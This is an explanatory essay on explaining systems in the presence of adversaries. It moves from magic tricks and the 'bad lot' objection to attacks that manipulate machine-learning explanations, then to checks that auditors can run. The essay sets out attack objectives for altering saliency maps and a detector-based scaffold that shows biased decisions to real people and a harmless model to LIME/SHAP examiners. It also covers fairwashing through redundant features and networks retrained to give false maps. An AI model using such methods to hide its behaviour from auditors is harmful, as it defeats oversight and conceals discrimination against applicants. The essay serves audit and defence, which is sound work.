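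Experts can also get stuck on a first idea. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008), in *Why Good Thoughts Block Better Ones*, gave chess experts positions with a familiar winning sequence and a shorter, less familiar one. Players who had found the familiar sequence said they were looking for something better, but their eyes kept returning to the squares that mattered for the one they had already found. Nobody had deceived these players about the solution, so this can happen to an explainer even without an adversary.

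Benjamin Earl's act in the first season of *Fool Us* shows how sure experts can be of a wrong explanation. According to Magicana, a magic organisation, Earl asked Penn and Teller for a deck, spread it face up and openly tried to memorise the order before continuing the routine. Magicians on internet forums were certain that the hosts had given him a prearranged deck. The hosts had shuffled it on camera, but the producers cut the shuffle from the broadcast, so the forum users' theory fitted everything they had seen and was still wrong. Penn and Teller, who had shuffled the deck themselves, also believed that Earl had not fooled them. The judges behind the scenes knew that he had and gave him the trophy.

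The lack of a feeling of certainty is also a poor reason to reject an explanation. Rensink and Kuhn describe experiments in which people watched videos of tricks and tried to work out the methods. An "Aha" experience accompanied almost 40% of the correct solutions, so most came without one.

Performers sometimes invent an innocent explanation for evidence of the true method. *Magician REVEALS trick and still fools Penn & Teller!!!*, a page hosted by Worcester Polytechnic Institute, describes an act by Asi Wind that used a coffee mug. The mug was on stage to support a device that the trick needed, and Wind only afterwards gave it a reason in the story, so that it seemed to be there for a humorous pause. An explainer who accepts the joke as the mug's purpose may never ask what else it does.

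A familiar effect can also mislead an expert. When she recognises a trick, she ranks the standard method as the most likely explanation, and a performer who expects this can use a different one. Eric Mead did this at a few moments in his coin routine.

Software can inherit the human list of candidate explanations, along with its errors. Zaghi-Lara, Gea and colleagues (2019), in *Playing magic tricks to deep neural networks untangles human deception*, trained a network to follow coins in sleight-of-hand videos. When a coin was out of sight, a person marked where she thought it was, and the network learned from her guesses. In two of the five main tricks, it placed the coin in a closed fist that didn't contain it, as a human spectator would.

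In another trick, the network detected a coin that people tend to miss because the magician has drawn their attention elsewhere. But when he deliberately performed one trick badly so that people could see the coin fly between his hands, the network missed it because the coin was sideways and looked like a rod. The demonstration was small, and the researchers tested the network on the same videos that supplied its training frames. Still, it suggests that a person and a program can have different blind spots, provided the program has not learned the person's guesses too well.

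### The best of a bad lot

Philosophers call the usual way of choosing among candidates "inference to the best explanation", a name from Gilbert Harman's 1965 article of that title. It is a form of abductive reasoning, in which the explainer believes whichever candidate would best account for the evidence. Bas van Fraassen objected in *Laws and Symmetry* (1989) that this candidate may be only "the best of a bad lot". His argument runs roughly as follows:

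1. The explainer can compare only explanations that somebody has thought of.
2. The comparison shows at most that one of them is better than the others.
3. To believe that one, she must also think that the true explanation is probably among those she compared.
4. The comparison gives her no reason to think so.

The comparison alone therefore doesn't justify belief. Van Fraassen adds that many theories nobody has formulated would probably explain the evidence at least as well as the current best one. These theories contradict each other, so most of them must be false, and he sees no reason to expect the one people happened to think of to be an exception.

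Stathis Psillos (1996), in *On van Fraassen's Critique of Abductive Reasoning*, replied that scientists' background knowledge excludes most conceivable theories before they compare the few serious ones left, which gives them a reason to expect the truth among those few. On this view, step 4 is correct about the comparison, but background knowledge can supply the reason.

Peter Lipton (1993), in *Is the Best Good Enough?*, argued that someone who can rank explanations reliably can also rank an explanation against its own denial. One of the two must be true, so the candidates can't both be false. He also argued that reliable ranking depends on background theories that are themselves mostly true. Scientists chose those theories through earlier comparisons, so anyone who grants that scientists rank reliably should also grant that the theories they compared have often included a true one.

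Jonah Schupbach (2014) argues in *Is the Bad Lot Objection Just Misguided?* that the objection wrongly faults inference to the best explanation for a problem with the candidates. A valid argument can have false premises without any fault in the rules of logic. Similarly, inference to the best explanation is a rule for drawing a conclusion from a given set of candidates, and a poor set is a separate failure.

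All this assumes that the truth doesn't depend on who is looking for it. That holds for the structure of an atom, which doesn't change when physicists develop a good theory of it. But a performer who knows the explainer's list can choose a method because the list omits it. This lowers the probability that her list includes the true method, which step 3 requires her to think is high. Even if her list once covered nearly every method in use, it may cover fewer of them after she publishes it.

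This does the most damage to Psillos's reply, because the background knowledge that shortens the explainer's list also helps the adversary predict what is on it. Lipton's argument from denial is still logically correct, but it becomes hard to use. Either "he used his sleeve" or "he did not use his sleeve" must be true, but to rank them the explainer has to judge how well the evidence fits the second, a hypothesis that covers methods she has never imagined.

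Lipton's argument from background theories holds up better. A performer can't change the way coins fall or make a solid table porous, so a spectator's general knowledge still rules out many explanations. Schupbach's distinction doesn't make her conclusion any safer, but it shows that an adversary can defeat her by manipulating the list of candidate explanations, without interfering with how she compares them.

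The adversary's advantage is limited because he needs a method that isn't on the list, works well and doesn't take too many resources, and such methods are scarce. Most performers on *Fool Us* didn't fool the hosts, although a determined adversary would probably do better. The adversary strengthens the bad-lot objection only to the extent that he can find new methods.

### Giving the unlisted method a probability

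To account for the objection, the explainer can add an entry called "not on our list" to the candidate explanations and give it a share of the probability.

Suppose a coin vanishes from a performer's hands. Explanation A is that he kept it in the hand that first held it, as in the French Drop. Explanation B is that it went up his sleeve. Before looking further, the explainer assigns prior probabilities of 0.6 to A, 0.3 to B and 0.1 to "not on our list". The performer then opens the hand that first held the coin, and it is empty. The explainer now estimates the likelihoods, which are the chances of seeing that empty hand under each explanation. She uses 0.05 for A, since he would have had to get rid of the coin first, 0.5 for B and, for now, 0.5 for the unlisted methods.

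She applies Bayes's rule by multiplying each prior by its likelihood and dividing each product by their total. The products are 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03 for A, 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 for B and 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 for the unlisted methods. They add up to 0.23, so B now has a probability of 0.15/0.23, or 65%. If she had left out the unlisted methods, the total would have been 0.18 and B's probability would have been 83%.

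The likelihood of 0.5 for the unlisted methods was a guess, and it may be far too low when there is an adversary. An adversary who has prepared a new method can arrange to show an empty hand every time. The likelihood is then 1, which raises the product to 0.1 and the total to 0.28.

| Treatment of "not on our list" | A (kept in the hand) | B (sleeve) | Not on our list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 17% | 83% | – |
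| Prior 0.1, likelihood 0.5 | 13% | 65% | 22% |
| Prior 0.1, likelihood 1 | 11% | 54% | 36% |
| Prior 0.26, likelihood 1 | 6% | 30% | 64% |

(Some rows don't add up to exactly 100% because of rounding.)

Leaving out the third entry has the same effect on B as giving the unlisted methods a likelihood of zero. So even if the explainer can't estimate that likelihood, she can use her other numbers to bound B's probability between 54% and 83%. Against an adversary who controls the evidence, she should use the lower end.

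The prior for the third entry matters even more. If she keeps A twice as likely as B and assumes that the adversary can stage the evidence, B drops below 50% once that prior exceeds about 12%. The last row of the table uses 26%, the share of acts that fooled Penn and Teller. This is only a rough guide, but a record of past failures is a better basis than a figure chosen because it looks small. In some of those acts, the hosts may have thought of the right method and dismissed it, and a less experienced explainer would presumably need a higher number.

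Each further repetition of the trick would make an explainer who compares only A and B surer of the sleeve, even as B becomes less probable. Suppose the performer shows an empty hand a second time, and the likelihoods are the same as before, with 1 for the unlisted methods. The second empty hand favours B over A by ten to one, just as the first did, but it also favours the unlisted methods over B by two to one. B falls from 54% to 42%, and "not on our list" rises to 57%.

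She needs evidence that the adversary couldn't prepare. Suppose she unexpectedly searches his sleeve after one performance. She expects to find a coin there with probability 0.9 if B is true and 0.1 otherwise, so finding one raises the probability of B from 54% to 91%. But if he foresaw the search and always hides a spare coin there when he uses the new method, finding one raises it only to 57%.

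### When to decline

Whether she should offer an explanation depends on how bad a mistake would be, as well as on the probabilities. Let *w* be the loss from a wrong explanation and *d* the smaller loss from declining to give one, and suppose a right explanation brings no loss. If her best candidate has probability *p*, explaining has an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*w*. She should explain only if this is less than *d*, which means that *p* must be greater than 1 − *d*/*w*. If a wrong explanation is four times as bad as none, she needs *p* above 75%. She would then announce that the coin went up the sleeve if she left out the third entry, but decline to explain if she included it.

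Declining that claim doesn't mean saying nothing. She can make a weaker claim that the evidence does support:

- "The coin went up his sleeve" requires a high probability for B.
- "He could have produced this effect with his sleeve" requires only knowledge that the method works.
- "He probably didn't keep the coin in that hand" requires a low probability for A.
- "I know of no method that fits" requires an honest search.

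The claim against A is more robust than the claim for B. In the first three rows of the table, A stays between 11% and 17%, while B ranges from 54% to 83%. But this depends on the low likelihood for A being realistic. If the performer can keep the coin in that hand and still make the hand look empty, that undermines the claim against A too.

It is easy to mistake evidence that someone could have used a method for evidence that he did. A magician who bends a spoon by sleight of hand proves only that a self-described psychic could have done it that way. That is often enough, because it removes the reason to believe in psychic powers. But a loan applicant may want to know what actually counted against her, not just what could have.

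The hosts of *Fool Us* could not explain Harry Keaton's sponge-and-rock act, and they were sensible not to guess at a method. But they went too far in crediting him with inventing the effect, which had older precursors. The fact that they hadn't seen it before didn't show that nobody in the history of magic had done it. An explainer who declines to guess should report the limits of her own list of explanations and leave open whether a better-informed colleague could add to it.

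An adversary may also want the examiner to decline to give an explanation. On *Fool Us*, a performer wins if the hosts can't work out how the trick was done. A bank might prefer "we cannot explain this model" to an accurate account of how the model treats applicants. If it can keep using the model anyway, it has an incentive to make the model baffling. The cost of declining, *d*, therefore depends partly on what the recipient does next. If a regulator treats an unexplained model as unapproved, the bank has a reason to help the examiner, and she loses less by admitting that she doesn't know.

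## Checking the explanation of a single input

The owner of a model can try to make it hard to understand. An outsider controls only what he submits, but a barely visible change to one input can completely change its explanation. *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, 2017) gives a medical example. Software labels a tissue image malignant and highlights the region that mattered most, and a doctor may use the highlight to choose where to take a biopsy. If someone has altered the image to move the highlight without changing the label, she may take tissue from the wrong place, and she can't detect the tampering from the label because it is still correct.

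### Why a small change can be enough

The effect doesn't require a large network. Take a model with two features:

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + 0.01 sin(1000 x₂)

Its gradient is (1, 10 cos(1000 x₂)). With x₁ = 1, three nearly identical inputs give these results:

| x₂ | Output | Gradient | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | (1, 10) | (1, 0) |
| 0.00157 | 1.01 | (1, 0) | (1, 0.01) |
| 0.00314 | 1.00 | (1, −10) | (1, 0) |

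As x₂ goes from 0 to 0.00157, the output changes by only 0.01, but the second feature goes from being ten times as important as the first to having no importance. When x₂ reaches 0.00314, the output is back at 1 and the second feature's slope has changed sign. Someone who wanted a slightly higher output would increase x₂ from 0 but decrease it from 0.00314.

The cause is curvature, the rate at which a function's slope changes. The sine term adds at most 0.01 to the output, but it repeats every 0.0063 units of input, so it is steep and a small change in the input can reverse its slope. A linear function has the same slope everywhere, so no change to the input can alter its gradient.

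Curvature is also easy to miss. The wave is steepest at x₂ = 0, so its curvature there is zero. An examiner who measured curvature only there would think the explanation was stable.

The last column of the table uses integrated gradients. This attribution method averages the gradient along a straight line from a reference input, here (0, 0), to the input being explained, then multiplies the average by the distance covered. The wave's rises and falls cancel out, so the second feature's score never exceeds 0.01.

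### How an attacker finds the change

On a photograph, an attacker has to search for a suitable change. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, write the search as the minimisation of

L = ‖h(x̃) − r‖² + γ‖f(x̃) − f(x)‖²

where x is the original image, x̃ the altered one, f the classifier's output scores and h the attribution. The first term shrinks as the attribution approaches r, the map that the attacker wants. The second grows if the classifier's scores move, and γ sets how much that matters. The program starts from the original image, changes the pixels in small steps that lower L, and keeps every pixel within its valid range. Neither term measures how visible the change is, although the altered images in the experiments stayed very similar to the originals.

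Ghorbani and colleagues maximise the difference between the old and new attributions while keeping the predicted class the same and limiting the visibility of the change by altering no pixel by more than ε. The difference can be a loss of importance for the top *k* pixels, a shift in the map's centre of mass, or a gain in importance for a region the attacker chooses.

Many networks consist of units called ReLUs, which output zero for a negative input and pass a positive one through unchanged. The output of such a network is made of flat pieces that meet at kinks. The gradient is constant on each piece, so the search has no direction to follow. Both teams therefore ran the search with softplus units, a rounded version of ReLUs, and then tested the finished image on the original network. The flat pieces don't make the explanation safe, because a small step across a kink can still change the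 gradient abruptly.

### Five goals

An attacker may also want to change the label. In *On the Effectiveness of Explanation-Aware Adversarial Training*, Hahnemann, Noppel and colleagues (2026) distinguish five goals by what the attacker does to the prediction and the explanation. They add the explanation-only goal to an earlier classification by Noppel and Wressnegger.

| Goal | Prediction | Explanation | What an analyst would see |
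|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction-only | alter | ignore | A wrong label, with a map that may or may not look odd |
| Explanation-preserving | alter | preserve | A wrong label, with the map that the original image would have had |
| Explanation-only | ignore | alter | A misleading map, with a label that may be right or wrong |
| Prediction-preserving | preserve | alter | The original label, with misleading reasons for it |
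| Dual | alter | alter | A wrong label, with a different map that may seem to support it |

Researchers measure an attack's success by comparing the doctored input with the original. The analyst usually has only the doctored input, so she can't see that the explanation has changed. She can check whether it looks plausible, but Noppel and Wressnegger point out that an attacker can use the genuine explanation of another real input as his target.

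### The first experiments

Ghorbani and colleagues attacked 512 photographs from the standard ImageNet collection that the network SqueezeNet had classified correctly. They tested plain gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, which traces differences from a reference input back through the network. They compared maps by the ranking of the pixels and by the number of pixels that stayed in the top 1,000.

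"Interpretation of Neural Networks Is Fragile" tested how small changes to an image affect maps of the pixels that matter most to a classifier's decision. When every pixel value was randomly shifted up or down by 8, on average fewer than 30% of the 1,000 highest-ranked pixels stayed in the top 1,000, whichever explanation method was used. Deliberate attacks disrupted the maps far more without changing the classifier's label. In one case, the highlighted area moved from a truck to the cloud above it. Integrated gradients was the hardest method to attack, but its maps could still be disrupted.

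The 30% figure overstates the harm from random noise. The paper's appendix reports that noise hardly altered the overall shape of the maps. The top 1,000 pixels are only about 2% of an image of the usual size for such networks, and a pixel near the cutoff can easily drop out.

Explanations that cite training examples were fragile too. An influence function estimates which training examples most affected a prediction. On 200 photographs of roses and sunflowers, an attack replaced an average of three of the five most influential examples. In one case, the network's confidence in the label "sunflower" increased, while the most influential examples changed from sunflowers to roses.

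Ghorbani and colleagues attribute the fragility partly to the number of features. They illustrate this with a single unit S = g(w·x), where *w* is a list of weights with Euclidean length 1. If an attacker moves every feature by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the gradient changes by a factor proportional to ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the weights' absolute values. For *d* weights of equal size, that sum is √d, which is about 55 for the 3,072 values in an image from CIFAR-10, a dataset of small pictures, and 388 for a 224 × 224 colour photograph. The attacks were indeed less effective on the CIFAR-10 images, although the researchers used a different network for them.

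But the single unit can't explain a change in the features' order of importance, because all its features gain or lose importance by the same factor. The order can change only if the model combines several terms that curve differently, as the sine example does.

Dombrowski and colleagues showed that an attacker can choose what the new map looks like as well as disrupt the old one. For each of six attribution methods, they ran 100 attacks on the network VGG-16, each time altering one ImageNet image so that its map would match another image's. The resulting maps closely resembled the targets. Every classification stayed the same, and the output scores typically changed by about 0.001. In one demonstration, the heat map displayed the text "this explanation was manipulated". Attacks on three other networks gave comparable results.

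### A bound on how far the explanation can move

Dombrowski and colleagues also derived a limit on such changes for gradient maps. Let *p* and *q* be two nearby inputs with the same output, and let *h* be the gradient scaled to length 1. Then

‖h(p) − h(q)‖ ≤ |λ| · d(p, q)

All the inputs that share this output form a surface. λ is the surface's greatest curvature in the neighbourhood, and d(p, q) is the shortest distance between inputs p and q along the surface. If the surface winds back and forth, two images can look almost identical and still be far apart along it. In a network of softplus units, the limit on λ is proportional to β, which sets how sharply the units bend. Lowering β therefore tightens the bound, and defences that smooth the explanation rely on this.

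In the sine example, the inputs with x₂ = 0 and x₂ = 0.00314 have the same output. They are 0.003 apart in a straight line but 0.020 apart along the curve of equal output. The bound is the greatest curvature, 10,000, times the distance along the curve, which is about 200. Two arrows of length 1 cannot differ by more than 2, so the bound is correct but useless here. It protects a defender only when curvature times distance is well below 2.

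### How much the adversary has to know

Those attacks use the network's derivatives, so the adversary must know the model. Hahnemann and colleagues measured what such an adversary can do to GradCAM when the model has not been hardened against attack. They tried to make a network mislabel CIFAR-10 images and also produce a square heat map. Their best strategy aimed for the wrong label that the network already ranked highest. Almost no image kept its correct label, and 99.3% of the maps were close enough to a square to count as fooled, under a threshold based on seven annotators' judgments.

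Even with full knowledge, the attack needed a good strategy. When the researchers simply pushed the network away from the correct label, only 22.6% of the maps passed the same threshold, because the search mainly raised confidence in the wrong label.

An adversary can do some damage with much less. Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo (2025), in *EXIAA*, present an attack that uses only the model's predictions and attributions. To attack a photograph of a dog, the program

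1. finds the class that the model considers second most likely, such as "cat";
2. takes the cat picture that the model classifies most confidently;
3. computes that picture's attribution and keeps the pixel values with the highest positive scores;
4. blends those values faintly into the dog photograph.

The attacker needs a stock of pictures from the other class, but no derivatives or repeated search. The researchers tested the attack on ImageNet and compared it with random noise. They measured the total change in the attribution as a percentage of the original attribution, and this figure can exceed 100%. With the faintest blend and the top 20% of positive values, the attack changed DeepLIFT SHAP attributions by 89% on ViT-B16, a transformer network, compared with 41% for noise. The model's confidence changed by about 1.4 percentage points.

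On ResNet-18, an older type of network, the attack's advantage over noise was much smaller, at 49% compared with 42%. With only the top 1% of values, noise did slightly better, at 15% compared with 12%. Noise also disturbed the image and the prediction less. The attack is therefore a serious threat to some models but little better than noise on others. A large total change also doesn't mean that the new map gives the explanation the attacker wanted. AttaXAI does steer the map towards a chosen target, but only through repeated changes.

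An adversary may know the model but not which explanation method the analyst will use. *A simple defense against adversarial attacks on heatmap explanations* (2020) hypothesizes that attacks transfer poorly between methods because they exploit local irregularities in the gradient. Hahnemann and colleagues count at least 150 methods and note that a defender could choose among them at random. This would make attacks harder, but related methods share much of their calculation, so an attack that fools one may well fool several.

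Most of this research uses images, and the results may not carry over to loan records or malware detectors. A loan record has far fewer features than an image, which should leave less room for many tiny changes to add up, and some features, such as an applicant's number of children, can only change by whole numbers. A malware author has to keep the program working, but the changes may not need to be imperceptible if nobody reads the raw code.

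The closest evidence from 2026 outside images concerns time series such as heart recordings. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Explanation for Time Series Classifiers via Dual-Target Attacks* (2026) presents an attack that changed predictions to a chosen false label on four datasets while keeping the explanation close to the original. The paper challenges the common assumption that a stable, plausible explanation indicates a trustworthy decision.

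### A checking procedure

An analyst who suspects an input can run several checks without having the original:

1. Save the input, the prediction, the explanation method, its settings and the seed.
2. Explain slightly altered copies that keep the same label.
3. Explain the input with methods that work in different ways.
4. Measure how well the resulting explanations agree.
5. Run the same checks on ordinary inputs from a trusted source.
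6. Verify the label without using the explanation.

The copies should keep the label because, as Noppel and Wressnegger note, "Why is this a cat?" is a different question from "Why is this a dog?" They should also lie at several distances from the input. In the sine example at x₂ = 0, a step of 0.0001 lowers the second feature's slope only from 10 to 9.95, so the explanation seems stable, but a step of 0.00157 lowers the slope to zero.

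The trusted inputs show how much instability is normal. In Ghorbani's experiments, random noise disrupted the top 1,000 pixels of ordinary photographs, so a low score alone is weak evidence of tampering. Suppose, for illustration, that one input in 1,000 is doctored, and that a check flags 90% of doctored inputs and 20% of ordinary ones. About one flagged input in 220 would be doctored. When attacks are much rarer than false alarms, most flagged inputs will be ordinary.

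A stable explanation is not strong evidence of honesty either. Random copies rarely move in the direction that would change the map most, so they can't rule out a nearby input with a very different explanation. The check may also miss an explanation-preserving attack, which is designed to keep the map looking normal. Hahnemann and colleagues' version reduced accuracy to about zero while hardly changing the maps. Only the sixth check addresses such attacks directly.

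A stable explanation can also be useless or come from a poor model. *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* (2026) points out that an explanation's stability under attack doesn't guarantee that the model relies on the right features. If a classifier recognises wolves by the snow behind them, its explanation could highlight the snow every time. Explanation software that returned the same map for every image would also be perfectly stable, but the map would explain nothing.

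Comparing methods works best against an adversary who prepared for only one of them. An adversary who knows the whole set can attack their average, a harder case that *A simple defense against adversarial attacks on heatmap explanations* also considers. Methods can also disagree without an attack. At x₂ = 0 in the sine example, the gradient makes the second feature ten times as important as the first, while integrated gradients give it a score of zero. Both calculations are correct, because the gradient describes a tiny change from the present input, while integrated gradients describe the whole path from the reference input.

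Two explanations can have a high rank correlation even when their top features differ. Spearman's rank correlation is 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where *n* is the number of features and *d* is each feature's change in rank. Suppose a lending model has ten features, and an adversary pushes the applicant's district from first place to fourth, so that three other features each move up one place. The squared changes add up to 12, and the correlation is 0.93, even though the district has dropped out of the top three. If the recipient reads only the top three features, the analyst should compare those separately.

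Rankings omit the size of each feature's effect and sometimes its direction. If the analyst ranks features by absolute value, gradients of (1, 10) and (1, −10) give the same ranking, although increasing the second feature raises the output under the first gradient and lowers it under the second.

### When the model itself is unstable

Sometimes an explanation changes because the model behaves differently at two nearby inputs. Ghorbani and colleagues stress that a gradient map can correctly describe the network's sensitivity both before and after an attack. In that case, the network is fragile and the explanation method is working as intended.

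The analyst can test this by using the explanation to predict what the model will do. At x₂ = 0 in the sine example, a slope of 10 predicts that raising x₂ by 0.0001 will raise the output by 0.001, which is almost exactly right. It also predicts that raising x₂ by 0.01 will raise the output by 0.1, but the output falls by about 0.005. The explanation is faithful only for very small changes.

The analyst should report that range along with the explanation, because a loan applicant can't use advice that stops holding once her income changes by more than a few cents. Averaging over nearby inputs may give a steadier answer, but the analyst should also report the instability, because it means two nearly identical applicants could get contradictory advice.

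The analyst has to test different predictions for other explanation methods. For LIME, she can generate new altered copies of the input and check whether the fitted sum reproduces the model's scores. For a heat map, she can cover the highlighted region and check whether the score drops, although the covered picture is an off-distribution query and the model may react to the patch itself. If a gradient fails to predict the output even for the smallest changes the computer can measure reliably, she should suspect the explanation software or the person who supplied it.

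## Checking whether the model or the whole system was built to mislead

The person who builds a model can mislead an examiner about every input at once, while an outsider who doctors a photograph has to start again with the next one. The builder may also need to know very little about the examiner's procedure.

### Telling test queries from real applicants

Many of the altered copies that LIME and SHAP feed to a model look nothing like real data. For tables of numbers, LIME can add random noise to every feature, so a field that is always 0 or 1 in real records might come out as 0.63. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (*Fooling LIME and SHAP*, 2019) plotted real criminal records alongside such copies and found that the two were distributed very differently. They reasoned that a model's owner could automatically tell real records from altered copies and use this to hide a bias.

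Their construction combines a biased model *f*, a harmless model ψ and a detector that judges whether an input is real:

e(x) = f(x) if the detector judges x to be real, and ψ(x) otherwise.

Real people get the biased decisions. The explanation software mostly gets answers from ψ, so its explanation describes ψ.

Slack and colleagues tested this on records of 6,172 defendants in Broward County, Florida (the COMPAS data), on crime figures for 1,994 US communities and on about 1,000 German loan applicants. They made the biased models as extreme as possible. The first labelled a defendant high-risk if he was African American and low-risk otherwise, the second used only a community's racial make-up, and the third used only the applicant's gender. For the first two datasets, the harmless model used an invented feature unrelated to race. For the loans, it used the repayment rate as a share of income.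 The results are for the 10% of records that they had kept out of training:

| Data | LIME: harmless feature takes first place | SHAP: harmless feature takes first place | Agreement with the biased model (LIME attack) | Agreement with the biased model (SHAP attack) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 100% | 84% | 100% | 91% |
| Communities | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| Loan applicants | 91% | 85% | 100% | 80% |

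SHAP was harder to fool when ψ used two invented features. Race then stopped being the top-ranked feature for only 67% of the defendants and 71% of the communities. SHAP's scores must add up to a fixed total, which tends to spread importance over several features.

The 100% result for SHAP on the communities overstates the attack's success, because the combined model disagreed with the biased one on a quarter of them. If the invented feature was 0 as often as 1, ψ would agree with the biased model half the time by chance, so the 25% disagreement suggests that the detector sent about half of the real communities to ψ. In that case, the explanation was partly true, and the combined model applied only some of the bias the owner wanted to hide.

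This is a gray-box attack. The owner has to know how the examiner generates her altered copies, but not her seed, her exact settings or which applicants she will choose. He can generate similar copies himself and train the detector on them. The attack on LIME worked equally well when Slack and colleagues changed the measure of distance or how quickly the weight π falls with distance. For SHAP, building the detector with 10 reference records and then running the explanation with 5 or 15 made no difference.

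The detector doesn't have to be perfect. One measure of its quality is the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed copies and false alarms. LIME was very vulnerable once the score passed 0.8. The attack began to affect SHAP at about 0.45, but hiding the bias completely required a very accurate detector.

A model built to fool LIME did not fool SHAP, and models built to fool SHAP had mixed success against LIME. However, an owner could presumably train a detector on the copies that both methods generate. Better sampling makes the copies resemble real records, so a detector has more trouble telling them apart.

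An auditor can also check whether the explanation predicts decisions about real people. For one defendant, LIME gave race a weight of −0.42 before the attack and 0 afterwards, while the invented feature's weight went from 0 to 0.42. If the second explanation were right, defendants of the same race who differ in the invented feature would get different decisions, but they would get the same one. The auditor needs real records that include race, and the model's decision on each, but doesn't need access to the model's internals.

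With the same records, the auditor can compare decisions by race, which would immediately expose Slack's models. A weaker bias would be harder to establish because race may be correlated with features that the owner can lawfully use. Bordt and colleagues nevertheless argue that examiners usually do better by testing decisions directly than by testing the explanations.

### Two features that always agree

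An owner can also change an explanation without a detector. Suppose that x₁ is an applicant's gender, coded 1 or −1, and that x₂ is an internal customer code that the bank always sets to the same value. For any number *c*, the bank could use the model

f(x₁, x₂) = (1 − c)x₁ + c·x₂

Every real applicant has x₁ = x₂, so the output is always x₁, whatever *c* is. But *c* determines the gradient:

| c | Gradient (gender, code) | Output for a real applicant (1, 1) | Output for an invented applicant (1, −1) |
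|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | (0, 1) | 1 | −1 |
| 10 | (−9, 10) | 1 | −19 |

Gender seems to have no influence when c = 1, but when c = 10, being coded 1 seems to count against an applicant. No test on real applicants can distinguish these models.

*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev and colleagues, 2020) gives a similar example of a bank whose model weights gender at 0.9 and income at 0.1, which discriminates heavily against women. The bank then adds the tax each applicant paid as an input, which is always 0.4 times income. Since 0.4 × income − tax is zero for everyone, the bank can add 1,000 times that quantity to the model without changing anyone's score. The weights become 0.9 for gender, 400.1 for income and −1,000 for tax.

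A common form of attribution multiplies each weight by the applicant's value for that feature. For a woman, coded −1, with an income of 1 on the bank's scale, the contributions used to be −0.9 for gender and 0.1 for income. They are now −0.9 for gender, and 400.1 and −400 for the two financial features. The total is still −0.8, but gender looks negligible by comparison.

The bank could not reduce gender's contribution, because income and tax don't determine gender. It could only make the other contributions enormous. An auditor who sees large contributions that nearly cancel should look for features that duplicate each other and add their contributions together. Here the sum is 400.1 − 400 = 0.1, which is what income contributed originally. The customer code is harder to handle, because it lets the bank reduce gender's contribution to zero, and an auditor has to discover what the code means.

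The general argument assumes that real data occupy only a thin surface in the space of possible inputs. If there are *D* features and the surface has *d* dimensions, the data determine a model's slope in only *d* directions. The other D − d slopes are free. Anders and colleagues prove that, for any classifier with bounded slopes and any target explanation, there is another classifier that agrees with the first on the whole surface and whose gradient map is close to the target:

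mean squared error ≤ d/D

The proof first scales both maps so that no entry is larger than 0.5 in absolute value. Each direction that the data determine can then add at most 1 to the total squared error, and the free directions add nothing. Dividing the total by the number of features gives the bound.

For a picture with 3,072 values that varied in only 30 directions, the bound would be about 0.01. For the bank's three features, which vary in two directions, it is 0.67, so the theorem guarantees the bank almost nothing. The worked example shows that the bank can still mislead people, but the theorem's guarantee is strong only for data with many redundant features.

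The result shows that no amount of agreement on real data can certify a gradient explanation, but it doesn't give the owner a way to find the second classifier. For neural networks, Anders and colleagues approximated it by training a network to match both the original outputs and a target map in the shape of the number 42. On three collections of small images, the maps reached a similarity of about 0.8 to the target, where 1 means identical, and accuracy changed by about 0.2%. One such network produced misleading maps under plain gradients, gradients multiplied by the input, and integrated gradients.

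The theorem also doesn't establish which explanation is correct. When c = 1, the gradient is (0, 1), so the explanation is faithful to the formula, but a recipient would be wrong to conclude from this that the bank treats men and women alike. The versions of the formula differ only for applicants who don't exist now but might later if the bank changed how it assigned its codes.

Anders and colleagues propose keeping only the part of the gradient that lies along the data surface. In the two-feature example, this reduced explanation is (0.5, 0.5) for every value of *c*, so a large difference between it and the full explanation is a warning sign. The auditor needs the model's derivatives and enough real data to estimate the surface. Estimating it for the CIFAR-10 images took about 48 hours on four graphics processors. An owner who knows about this check can train against the reduced explanation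 too, but the reduced explanation was considerably harder to manipulate in the experiments.

### Networks retrained to give false maps

A year earlier, *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation* (Heo, Joo and Moon, 2019) had shown that an owner can falsify a large network's saliency maps with little loss of accuracy. The researchers took three trained image classifiers and continued training them with an extra penalty that shrank as the maps approached what the owner wanted. The changes carried over to images the networks had not seen during this training.

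Heo and colleagues retrained some networks to produce useless maps by making GradCAM highlight the edges of every picture. This worked on 89.2% of 10,000 test images for the network VGG19, 97.3% for ResNet50 and 81.8% for DenseNet121. They retrained others to produce specifically false maps, which were meant to swap the explanations of an elephant and a fire truck in collages containing both. When the target was layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which traces a score backwards through the network, the swap worked on about 95% of collages for VGG19, about a third for ResNet50 and none for DenseNet121. A plausible false explanation seems to be harder to build than a meaningless one, though the researchers set the thresholds for success themselves.

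The original networks put the right label first on 72% to 76% of images. Retraining reduced this by 0.2 to 3.1 percentage points, depending on the network and the goal. A regulator who didn't know the original accuracy would probably not notice the drop. Heo and colleagues also retrained a model that predicts income from census records, so that LRP no longer showed its reliance on race and sex. Its accuracy was essentially unchanged.

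They write that a regulator could not detect the bias in such a model without the original model or the training data. But their own results suggest a way to detect it. They blanked out parts of 10,000 images in order of importance and measured how quickly the classifier's score fell. When the order came from a retrained DenseNet121's false map, the score fell more slowly than when they blanked out parts at random. The original network's map still worked well on the retrained network, which evidently still used much the same parts of each image.

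An auditor can compare the supplied map's ordering with a random one without seeing the original network. She needs only the map and permission to submit altered images. But blanked-out images are unlike normal inputs, so an owner with a detector like Slack's could recognize them and return prepared answers.

Using other explanation methods may also help. The ResNet50 network that fooled GradCAM on 97.3% of images fooled LRP on only 0.8% and a gradient map on none. But when Heo and colleagues trained the same network to fool LRP instead, it also fooled the gradient map on 81.1% of images and GradCAM on 42.1%. Agreement between two methods is therefore weak evidence that a network wasn't built to mislead. Small random changes to the weights didn't help distinguish the retrained network from the original, because both lost accuracy at similar rates.

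### Models with a hidden trigger

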